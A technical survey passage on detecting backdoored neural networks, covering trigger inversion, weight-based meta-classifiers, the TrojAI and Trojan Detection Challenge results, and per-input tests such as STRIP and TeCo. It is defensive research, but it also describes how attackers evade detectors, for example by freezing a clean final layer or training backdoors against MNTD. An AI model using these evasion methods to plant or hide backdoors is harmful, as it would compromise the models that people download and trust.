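ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts from the network's neurons instead of its classes. According to *DISTIL* (2025), it artificially activates particular neurons and measures the effect on the output. If a neuron pushes the output strongly towards one class, ABS searches for an input pattern that activates it and checks whether the pattern works as a trigger. This gives the search a specific goal, but neurons that are strongly linked to a class for legitimate reasons can cause false alarms. The method also needs a lot of computation.

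Neural Cleanse also raises false alarms, partly because clean networks can contain natural trojans, patterns that work like triggers although nobody planted them. Another TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, checks whether the features that a reconstructed trigger changes are largely the same ones that already distinguish the two classes. If so, it treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

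### Searching for more than patches

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, argue that earlier methods fail on unfamiliar triggers because each assumes a particular way of building one. UNICORN therefore searches for the way of building the trigger as well. In simplified form, it replaces the equation for a patch with

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

where $\phi$ is an invertible function that converts the picture into another representation. If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse trigger. If $\phi$ converts it into frequencies, a small mask can describe a faint wave across the whole picture. UNICORN optimises $\phi$, $m$ and $\Delta$ together, with constraints meant to separate the activations that belong to the backdoor from the rest. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its reconstructed triggers worked on 95.60%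 of pictures on average.

That figure does not measure false alarms, and a more flexible search may also find working triggers in clean networks. When Yang, Miller and Kesidis ran UNICORN on clean CIFAR-10 networks, it raised a false alarm in 48% of runs. They left it out of their Tiny ImageNet tests because it took too long.

BTI-DBF begins with the normal features, which are easier to find because the defender has clean images. It first learns which internal features the network needs to classify those images. It then trains a generator, a second network that alters images, to preserve those features and change the others as much as possible. If there is a backdoor, the generator should learn to produce something like its trigger, whatever form it takes. Yang, Miller and Kesidis found that the method as published flagged every clean network. With a stricter rule they added, it still flagged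 clean CIFAR-10 networks in 60% of runs, and it detected a simple patch at a poisoning rate of 0.1% only 12% of the time.

FeatureRE, from the TrojAI programme, also constrains the internal features. Its developers observed that pictures with the trigger lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice of activation space, so the method searches for a change that moves pictures onto such a slice. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% on a range of attacks, including WaNet.

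### Removing the class's own features

Yang, Miller and Kesidis address a different weakness. A class can be easy to reach because of a backdoor or because its normal features are very distinctive. A clean class with such features can hide the backdoor's target class or cause a false alarm.

In a linear classifier, for example, a clean class can look more suspicious than the target class. The score for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot y$, where $y$ is the input and $w_k$ is a list of weights, so the highest score for any input of length 1 is the length of $w_k$. Suppose the clean class's weights have length 10, and the target class's weights consist of a normal part of length 7 and a backdoor part of length 4 at right angles to it. The target class's highest score is then $\sqrt{7^2+4^2}$, or about 8.1, which is lower than the clean class's 10. If the search is limited to inputs at right angles to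 each class's own examples, the clean class's highest score falls to 0 and the target class's falls to 4.

Class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO) applies the same idea to deep networks. From ten clean images per class, the defender learns a mask $v_t$ over the features of the last convolutional layer. The mask keeps the features that the network needs to recognise class $t$. The defender then adds a penalty to the search,

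$$C_t(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h(x'),\ v_t\odot h(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $h$ gives the layer's features, $x_i$ are the $n$ clean images of class $t$, and the cosine measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction. The penalty steers the search away from changes that just make the picture look like class $t$.

It can be added to many existing detectors, including MMBD, which needs no images. MMBD searches for the input that gives a class the largest lead over the runner-up, on the theory that the network is overconfident about its backdoor. The table shows the percentage of runs with a correct result on CIFAR-10. Pictures of every class could carry the trigger, and each poisoning rate was close to the lowest at which the attack still worked well. For a backdoored network, a correct result also required naming the target class.

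| Detector | Clean networks | Patch, 0.1% | Blended pattern, 5% | WaNet, 5% | Input-aware, 5% | Label-consistent, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 76 | 56 | 34 | 74 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 72 | 100 | 34 | 32 | 4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 82 | 26 | 44 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 4 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 98 | 90 | 76 | 30 |
| MMBD with CSO | 96 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 84 | 76 |

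CSO helped Neural Cleanse most against warped and input-specific triggers, but did not reduce its false alarms. It helped MMBD most against the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack. Each figure comes from ten networks and five random starts, so differences of a few points mean little.

Detection also depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned. UNICORN had reported 95% detection for a patch at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 54% in these tests at 0.1%. Source-specific backdoors were even harder to detect. MMBD with CSO found 20% of those that used WaNet and 48% of those that used input-aware triggers. Its detection rate for a source-specific patch fell from 96% to 70% when Yang, Miller and Kesidis used a stealthier kind of poisoning they had designed. Detection stayed at 90% or higher against an attack aimed specifically at CSO.

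### Letting a diffusion model draw the trigger

Neural Cleanse keeps its patterns plausible by making them small. *DISTIL* uses a diffusion model instead, a network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step the method nudges the picture in the direction

$$g = \nabla_x \log\frac{f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)}{f(y_{\text{source}} \mid x)}$$

which makes the suspect network favour the target class over the source class. It repeats the process until the network gives the target a probability of at least 0.9. The defender then adds the generated pattern to source-class pictures and measures the average gap between the probabilities of the target and source classes. Patterns from clean networks look like noise and transfer poorly to other pictures, so a large gap suggests a backdoor.

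DISTIL searches each pair of classes separately and doesn't depend on one class being an outlier, which helps with attacks that have many targets. On eleven kinds of attack in which every class was a target, it scored between 81.3% and 90.8%, including 82% for WaNet and 89.6% for input-aware triggers. It can generate the pattern with or without clean images. The drawback is again the number of pairs, which is 16,770 for 130 classes.

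### The TrojAI tests

A detector's developers usually choose the attacks, the networks and the threshold in their own tests. In the TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020, NIST and its partners instead built sets of clean and backdoored networks, and research teams wrote detectors without seeing the networks used for scoring. By its end, the programme had produced 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from traffic sign recognition to malware detection and language.

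Detection rounds usually had three sets of networks. Teams received a labelled training set to develop their methods. NIST kept the test set and ran each team's software on it in isolated machines with no internet access. A team could submit a new version roughly every twelve hours, which could let it gradually tune its detector to the test set. NIST kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this. The training sets shrank from 1,000 networks in the first round to one clean and one backdoored network in some later ones.

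The test designers also had to keep a network's ordinary errors from being mistaken for a backdoor. If a network often confuses two signs anyway, a search can easily find a patch that makes it mistake one for the other. They therefore trained the networks to be accurate and, as far as was practical, resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that has no backdoor. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme.

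The programme first scored methods by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the second round, one team's inversion method had an AUROC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, much worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50%" every time. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, and the programme eventually made AUROC the main measure.

The table shows the best AUROC that the programme's teams achieved with inversion in each image-classification round, alongside DISTIL's later results.

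| Round | What made it difficult | Best programme team | DISTIL | DISTIL, hours per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Coloured polygons as triggers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| August 2020 | Up to 25 classes, colour filters, source-specific triggers | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| December 2020 | Networks trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| February 2021 | Up to two triggers, which may need the right place or colour | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
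| September 2022 | Up to 130 classes and four triggers | 0.86 | 0.80 | 14.4 |

The teams in these rounds could tune their detectors on hundreds of labelled networks of the same kind, an advantage that a company checking a single downloaded network would rarely have. One of their methods, TopoTrigger, generated several candidate triggers, favoured those in one connected piece, and passed their size, shape and colour to a classifier trained on the labelled networks. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

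In the programme's final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitive rounds, especially as networks grew larger. They report acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. But their results for inversion include two rounds with game-playing agents, where the method they describe does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger, so their assessment partly covers a broader family of methods.

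Attackers can adapt to inversion. A team at Indiana University, also in the programme, modified existing backdoors so that gradient-based inversion missed them, without making the attacks less effective.

### Object detectors and the cost of searching

Inversion takes much more computation for an object detector, which finds and labels every object in a picture. The defender has to consider which object is the victim, which class it should turn into, and where the trigger goes. The network also proposes many boxes that might contain objects, and the backdoor could affect any of them. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes to scan each network, but ABS, Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took 50 hours on average.

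ODSCAN, from the same group as K-Arm, narrows the search in stages. It first uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of victim and target classes most likely to be part of an attack. For each pair, it places a possible trigger near the victim objects and optimises it for a few steps to push all the boxes towards the target class. It then continues with only the boxes that have responded most strongly, and repeats this selection as the search goes on. The trigger has to be a polygon, but the search can change its shape. Finally, ODSCAN checks how often the trigger works and how confident the network is, to separate backdoors from ordinary adversarial patches.

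This brought the time down to a few hundred seconds. On 594 object detectors from two TrojAI rounds, 304 clean and 290 backdoored, Reese and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.94 for ODSCAN and 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification. Calling every detector clean would have scored 0.51, so the older methods were slow on this task and only slightly more accurate than that baseline.

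The assumptions that make ODSCAN fast also limit what it can find. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on backdoors that affect the whole scene, for example by making every object disappear or filling the picture with objects that are not there. ODSCAN missed all 216 backdoored networks. These attacks have no specific pair of victim and target classes for its first stage to find. Some also used patterned triggers such as chessboards, while ODSCAN searched for patches of a single colour. Increasing the optimisation steps from 30 to 100 made no difference.

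## Can a backdoor be seen in the weights alone?

Trigger inversion requires a new search for every suspect network, which can take hours, and it can miss kinds of triggers the search doesn't allow for. Another approach does the slow work once, in advance. The defender trains hundreds of networks, puts backdoors in about half of them, and then trains a meta-classifier (a classifier whose inputs are networks instead of pictures) to tell the two groups apart. Checking a new network may then take only seconds.

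### Learned queries

Networks are awkward inputs for a classifier. They can have millions of weights, and two networks may not even have the same number of layers. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, avoided the problem by comparing only the networks' outputs on a fixed set of $M$ images. These are artificial images, which the method optimises together with the meta-classifier:

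$$\min_{z,\,g}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\Big(g\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big),\,c_n\Big) + \lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M} R(z_m)$$

Here $f_n$ is the $n$th network, $c_n$ indicates whether it has a backdoor, $z_m$ are the images, $g$ is the meta-classifier, and $R$ keeps the images smooth. Checking a network takes one pass per image, and ten images were enough on MNIST.

Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,800 networks on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, half of them with a backdoor. They used different triggers to train and test the meta-classifier. Its AUROC was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on German traffic signs, and 0.94 on Tiny ImageNet. Random-noise images also worked on MNIST, but not reliably on traffic signs or Tiny ImageNet.

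MNTD, from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), also learns its queries. It trains the meta-classifier on networks with a broad mixture of attacks, so that it doesn't depend on one kind of attack. An attacker who knew the meta-classifier could train a backdoored network to evade it, so a more robust version sets part of the system to random values when the defender runs it, then retrains the rest. This version had an AUROC of about 90% against such attackers.

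Both methods need only a network's outputs, so they can check a network whose owner keeps the weights secret. Weight analysis requires access to the weights but is done without running the network.

### Turning weights into features

The size of a network's weights can give some information about whether it has a backdoor, although nobody has a good explanation of why. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, since they have to react strongly to a small trigger. They used networks from TrojAI's image round of September 2022 and measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norms of clean and backdoored networks overlapped so much that using them as a score was no better than guessing. But a random forest, a classifier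 made of many decision trees, classified about 64% of held-out networks correctly when given the norm of each set of weights separately.

TrojAI teams added many more features, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each layer's weights. They also used singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions.

Using the individual weights is harder because the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If two neurons swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights changes. Two networks trained from different random starting weights therefore rarely have matching neurons in the same positions.

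Means and norms don't depend on the order, and neither do singular values. Reordering a layer's inputs and outputs changes its weight matrix from $W$ to $PWQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are permutation matrices. If $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, then

$$PWQ = (PU)\,\Sigma\,(Q^\top V)^\top$$

so the singular values in $\Sigma$ stay the same. One TrojAI team went further and designed meta-classifiers that cannot depend on the order. For three weights, a general function has 13 coefficients up to second order. If the order must not matter, only four remain:

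$$a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

Reese and colleagues report that a meta-classifier of this type reached an AUROC of 0.80 using the raw weights of small networks from a cybersecurity round. A version that used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues reached 0.67. The raw-weight version often needs too much memory for larger networks.

### A linear classifier, step by step

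Huster and colleagues asked whether a flat boundary in weight space could separate clean networks from backdoored ones. Their method needs a set of networks labelled as clean or backdoored, with the same architecture as the network being tested.

The method first tests each block of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix, to see how well that block alone separates clean from backdoored networks, and keeps the best 25. Without this selection, an embedding table with 20 million weights could crowd out a normalisation layer whose 64 weights are more informative. If all the networks started from the same pretrained network, the method subtracts that network's weights, leaving only the changes from later training. It also divides each block by its standard deviation.

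For networks that started from random weights, the method can sort the values in each block. The lists $(0.2, -0.5, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, -0.5)$ both become $(-0.5, 0.1, 0.2)$. The first feature is then the smallest weight in the block, whichever neuron it belongs to. Sorting solves the ordering problem but discards each weight's original position.

The method then computes an AUROC for every remaining weight as if it were a detector by itself, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose scores are furthest from 0.5. Finally, it fits a logistic regression to these weights $\theta$:

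$$p(\text{backdoor}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot\theta + b)}}$$

The table shows the AUROC with and without sorting. The first four rows use networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition. Huster and colleagues say these networks started from random weights. The other rows use networks from the September 2022 round of TrojAI, which started from pretrained weights.

| Networks | Unsorted | Sorted |
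|---|---|---|
| Challenge, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped in three of the four challenge sets and made no difference in the fourth. It hurt in the TrojAI round, probably because neurons that start in the same place tend to keep the same role.

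The method generally needs about 50 labelled networks per architecture. A TrojAI language round with nine combinations of task and architecture provided only about 23 per combination, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Even with the test networks added to the training data, the average AUROC was only 0.77.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

To make the backdoors hard to find, the challenge's organisers started from clean networks and added each backdoor by further training, with penalties that kept the result similar to a clean network (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). The main detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored.

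Existing detectors did badly, with an AUROC of 73.7% for Neural Cleanse, 63.4% for MNTD and 62.9% for ABS. The winning team reached 99.98%. For the MNIST and CIFAR networks, it trained simple regression models on summary statistics of each layer's weights.

In another track, teams built backdoored MNIST networks to evade MNTD and two simpler detectors, and the best entries reduced MNTD's performance to chance level. The organisers then used one of these methods to build the networks for a final round. MNTD scored 49.8% on them, but one team scored 100% with a neural network that read the parameters directly. So a backdoor that evades one detector can still be easy to find with another. However, the scoring had rewarded attackers for evading MNTD and the two simpler detectors, not for hiding changes in the weights.

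### The TrojAI rounds

The table shows how well weight analysis performed in seven later TrojAI rounds. The second column gives the AUROC of one team's classifier, which used weight statistics and, in some cases, singular values. The third gives results for the standard version of Huster and colleagues' linear method, without sorting, and the last gives results for the best competing entry in their comparison.

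| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Language | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | – | – |

In the third malware round, the weight-statistics classifier also had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 for guessing, because it was sometimes confidently wrong. In most rounds it checked all the networks in less than an hour. Object detection took about 34 hours because the team extracted many more features.

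Reese and colleagues also found that detection accuracy fell as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. They argue that a large network has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor, whereas a small one needs larger, more visible changes. On a question-answering task, Huster and colleagues' method likewise did better on two simpler language models than on RoBERTa.

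But size may not be the only cause. Larger networks give the meta-classifier more features, so it needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and the experiments had few. Reese and colleagues also caution that the architectures aren't strictly comparable, since backdoors may be easier to see in networks like ResNet than in ones like VGG.

### Reading only the last layer

One way to avoid having so many features is to look only at the last layer, which has one list of weights $w_i$ and one constant $b_i$ for each class. The score for class $i$ is $w_i\cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the list of activations. If a trigger changes the activations by $\delta$, the target class $t$ wins when, for every other class $j$,

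$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot h + (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j) > 0$$

When the picture belongs to another class, the first term is normally negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can do this by making the target class's weights larger, pointing them in the direction of $\delta$, or raising $b_t$.

A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, looked for the first effect by adding up each class's weights and testing whether one sum was an outlier. The test was very fast, but *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught only 64.1% of backdoored networks in a varied collection. In some networks, the target class had an unusually high constant or an unusual spread of weights instead of a large sum.

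The detector DFBScanner therefore uses 62 measures of each class's weights and constant, including the mean, norm, variance and similarity to other classes. It combines some of these into one score per class and compares the network's profile of scores with the average profile of clean networks. If the two differ too much, it flags the network and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

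DFBScanner needs no images and takes about a millisecond per network on an ordinary processor. But Yu and colleagues first trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose its measures and thresholds. The best version uses separate choices for each combination of architecture and dataset. On their full benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner caught 97.2% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean networks. The false-alarm rate of 0.95% in the paper's abstract comes from a smaller subset. DFBScanner caught far fewer backdoors in some kinds of network, such as 66% for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

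More than 90% of the networks in this benchmark had backdoors, which would not be true of a public repository. If 1% of 10,000 networks were backdoored, a detector with these rates would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag about 415 clean ones.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, from the same group, presents HTell, which feeds random numbers into the network's head (its final part) in place of real activations. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of activation space that the network assigns to the target class, so random points land there unusually often. HTell averages each class's probability over these inputs and flags the network if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

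HTell is closely related to the test on sums of weights. If the head is a single layer and each random number is uniform between 0 and 1, the average score for class $i$ is

$$b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_{ik}$$

and the variance of the score is $\frac{1}{12}\sum_k w_{ik}^2$. The responses therefore reflect the class's constant and the size of its weights as well as their sum.

The random numbers must resemble the network's real activations. With uniformly distributed numbers, HTell detected 99.1% of backdoored ResNet18 networks but only 62.5% of backdoored EfficientNets, whose activations can be negative. Normally distributed numbers raised the EfficientNet rate to 96.8%. After calibration on 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones. Each network took about 13 milliseconds to check. Clean-label attacks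 and attacks with many target classes may not favour a single class, so they required a variant that compares the whole pattern of responses with that of clean networks.

An attacker can evade both detectors by taking the last layer from a clean network and keeping it fixed while training the backdoor into earlier layers. In the inequality above, $w$ and $b$ stay normal and only $\delta$ changes. This cut DFBScanner's detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, and HTell's to 10.7% and 5.0%. Attack success fell by 8 to 9 points in the DFBScanner tests, but in the HTell tests it rose slightly, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Feeding the random numbers in one block earlier restored HTell's detection rate to about 90%, though an attacker who expected this could try keeping that block fixed too.

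Weight analysis can also fail when the backdoor is in the architecture instead of the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites one that still worked on 96.2% of triggered images after full retraining on clean data.

### Do these detectors recognise backdoors or the way one laboratory makes them?

The networks used to train a meta-classifier usually come from one laboratory, with the same training code and a limited set of attacks. The meta-classifier could score well by learning the quirks of that process, then fail on a backdoor made by someone else.

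The detectors recognise some triggers they were not trained on. Huster and colleagues trained their method on Fashion-MNIST networks with a watermark trigger and tested it on networks with a checkerboard, then did the reverse. With sorting, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Yu and colleagues calibrated DFBScanner using a random half of the attacks for each combination of architecture and dataset. Detection fell by no more than about three points on any dataset, although half of the attacks in the test had also been used for calibration. In each study, however, one team had made all the networks in much the same way.

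Changing the architecture weakens detection far more. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns on traffic-sign networks with a BadNets backdoor. Both scored above 0.91 on a simple convolutional network but between 0.46 and 0.54 on MobileNetV2, which is close to guessing. Different architectures gave very different outputs for the same queries, even without a backdoor. ArcGen adds layers that adjust the outputs, and trains them so that a second classifier can't identify which architecture an output came from. This improved the AUROC on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5%, but the defender still has to train clean and backdoored networks of several architectures first.

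The TrojAI object-detection round in the table was hard for a similar reason. Its test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and in other ways, and the linear classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.52. The best competing method, which used a form of trigger inversion, scored 0.93.

TrojAI's evaluators also tested this problem directly, using detectors of all kinds. For the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, they ran each round's entries on the networks from the other two. Many entries that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's detectors became more general over time, and some of its February 2021 entries also did well on the August 2020 networks. The evaluators also found signs of overfitting to the training networks. However, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so teams had probably not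 tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

The same objection applies to the near-perfect scores in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Mazeika and colleagues made the backdoored networks by training clean ones further. If the clean networks in the competition did not get similar extra training, a detector could have separated the two groups partly by signs of that training rather than of the backdoor.

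A defender with many similar networks can look for outliers among them instead of using a labelled training set. Yu and colleagues mixed 18 backdoored networks with 382 clean ones and compared networks that shared an architecture and dataset. Their method, DFBScanner, found all 18 and wrongly flagged one clean network. This could suit a repository with many versions of the same model, but someone checking a single downloaded network would first have to find or train others to compare it with.

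## Can triggered images be caught as they arrive?

A defender who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can still use it and test each picture as it arrives. These tests disturb the picture or the network and measure how much the prediction changes. A network normally recognises a stop sign from many features, so disturbing enough of them changes its prediction. A trigger can usually determine the prediction on its own, so the prediction for a triggered picture may stay the same under a disturbance that would change the prediction for an ordinary picture.

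### STRIP: overlaying other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming picture with other pictures and check whether the network's predictions vary. In their demonstration, the attacker's target class is the digit 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied. When they added a small square trigger to the same 8, the network classified every blend as a 7.

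STRIP makes $N$ blended copies, each with a different clean picture. The network gives copy $n$ a probability $y_{n,i}$ for each of the $M$ classes, and STRIP averages the entropy of these predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

An entropy of 0 means the network is certain. The maximum for ten classes is about 3.3, reached when all ten are equally likely. STRIP flags the picture if $H$ falls below a cutoff.

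Suppose the classifier splits the probability between two classes as 0.6 and 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 and 0.5 for three blended copies of a clean picture. The entropies are 0.97, 0.47 and 1.00, so $H$ is 0.81. If the picture had a trigger, the classifier might give the target class 0.99, 0.999 and 0.98, and one other class the rest. The entropies would then be 0.08, 0.01 and 0.14, and $H$ would be 0.08.

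The defender sets the cutoff using only clean pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, the entropies of clean pictures had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Gao and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.28 because about 1% of clean pictures should score below it if the entropies are normally distributed. This cutoff would separate the two pictures in the example.

The formula doesn't measure whether the predictions agree. If the classifier confidently labeled one copy of a clean 8 as a 3 and another as a 0, both entropies would be near 0 and STRIP would flag the image.

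Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each trigger, with 100 blended copies per picture. When they set it to flag 1% of clean pictures (the false rejection rate), it let through 1.85% of triggered pictures (the false acceptance rate) for the square on MNIST and 0% for the other four combinations of trigger and dataset. In a test with a smaller network, most of the triggered pictures that got through no longer set off the backdoor.

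### Brighter pixels and corrupted pictures

STRIP needs clean pictures and the network's class probabilities, but many online services return only a label. SCALE-UP, from Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, works with labels alone. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum brightness, and computes the share of copies that keep the original label:

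$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(n\cdot x) = f(x)\big], \qquad S=\{3,5,7,9,11\}$$

If four of the five copies keep their label, the score is 0.8. A high score is suspicious.

SCALE-UP averaged an AUROC of 0.928 across six attacks on CIFAR-10. A second version uses 100 clean pictures per class to correct for classes that are naturally more stable, but this raised the average only to 0.933. Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, but it treats the network as a much simpler kind of model and assumes the training set contains about as many poisoned pictures as clean ones.

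*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which also needs only labels. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to each image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The image's score is the standard deviation of these levels.

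Suppose a clean picture's label changes at levels 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3 under five kinds of corruption, giving a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered picture might lose its label at level 1 under two kinds and keep it throughout under the other three, which counts as level 6, giving a standard deviation of 2.4. TeCo therefore flags an uneven reaction, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP flag a weak one. This means TeCo can still detect a trigger that breaks easily under some corruptions.

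TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and several kinds of network. Liu and colleagues say the method needs no clean images, but without any, a defender has to guess the cutoff score for flagging an image. On Tiny ImageNet with one network type, the average AUROC was 0.969, but a fixed cutoff of 1 classified only 65% of images correctly. Random guessing would have classified about 50% correctly, since about half of the test images had triggers.

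### Disturbing the network instead

Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far SCALE-UP can disturb a picture. The network's parameters have no such limit. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, change the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each feature and then rescale it:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $a$ is the incoming feature, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned in training. IBD-PSC multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last few of these layers, starting with the last and adding earlier ones until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean pictures. It then makes four more networks, each with one more altered layer than the one before.

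IBD-PSC runs each incoming picture through the original network and all five altered ones. It flags the picture if the altered networks' average confidence in the original network's label is above 0.9. Its average AUROC over seven attacks was 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on German traffic signs and 0.990 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that enlarging even one layer's parameters enough makes the model assign every picture to the target class. In practice, multiplying the first layer's parameters by 100,000 did this to all clean pictures for three attacks, but to only 0.44% of them for Adap-Patch. Small changes to several layers were more reliable.

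A user can also run IBD-PSC on a training set after training a network on it. On CIFAR-10, it caught all the poisoned pictures from three attacks and wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.1% of the clean ones. When the network was retrained without the flagged pictures, the attacks succeeded at most 0.9% of the time.

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was designed for training data from the start. It uses dropout, which switches off random neurons. Networks often use dropout during training, but PSBD applies it afterwards, when the network classifies the training pictures. In pilot tests on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the set poisoned, a suitable amount of dropout changed the predicted class of clean pictures about 80% of the time, but almost never changed that of poisoned pictures. Nearly all the clean pictures that changed class moved to the target class.

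Li and colleagues suggest that training biases some neurons towards certain classes, above all the target class. Dropout removes many of the features that identify a clean picture of a bird, so the bias determines the predicted class. The model already assigns the poisoned picture to the class that the bias favours. On Tiny ImageNet, however, most of the clean pictures that changed class moved to a class other than the target, so the new class isn't a reliable way to identify the target.

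PSBD's score measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the defender switches on dropout, and a small change is suspicious. The defender needs some clean pictures, but not their labels. An older measure, the spread of the network's confidence over repeated runs with dropout, separated pictures with simple BadNets patches from clean ones but was unreliable for WaNet.

### What each test needs and costs

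| Method | What it disturbs | Sign of a trigger | Access | Clean pictures | Extra predictions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The picture, by blending | Network stays certain | Class probabilities | Yes | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | The picture's brightness | Label stays the same | Labels | Optional | 5 |
| TeCo | The picture, by corruption | Label changes at uneven levels | Labels | Only to choose a good cutoff | Up to 75 |
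| IBD-PSC | Batch-normalisation layers | Confidence stays high | Weights | About 100 | 5 |
| PSBD | Neurons, by dropout | Probabilities stay the same | Network and training data | Yes, unlabelled | 3 in the pilot tests |

Extra predictions don't have to cause a proportional delay, because a graphics processor can handle several pictures at once. With ten blended copies, STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP slowed classification by only about 5% when they ran all the copies together. IBD-PSC can also be fast if all five altered networks run in parallel, but that requires about five times the memory, and with less memory it takes longer. TeCo stops testing a corruption once the label changes, so it often needs fewer than 75 predictions. A defender can also use fewer levels of severity, and with a single level TeCo needs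 15 predictions.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than computation, because triggered pictures are likely to be rare. If one picture in 10,000 has a trigger and STRIP wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures, only about one in a hundred flagged pictures will have a trigger.

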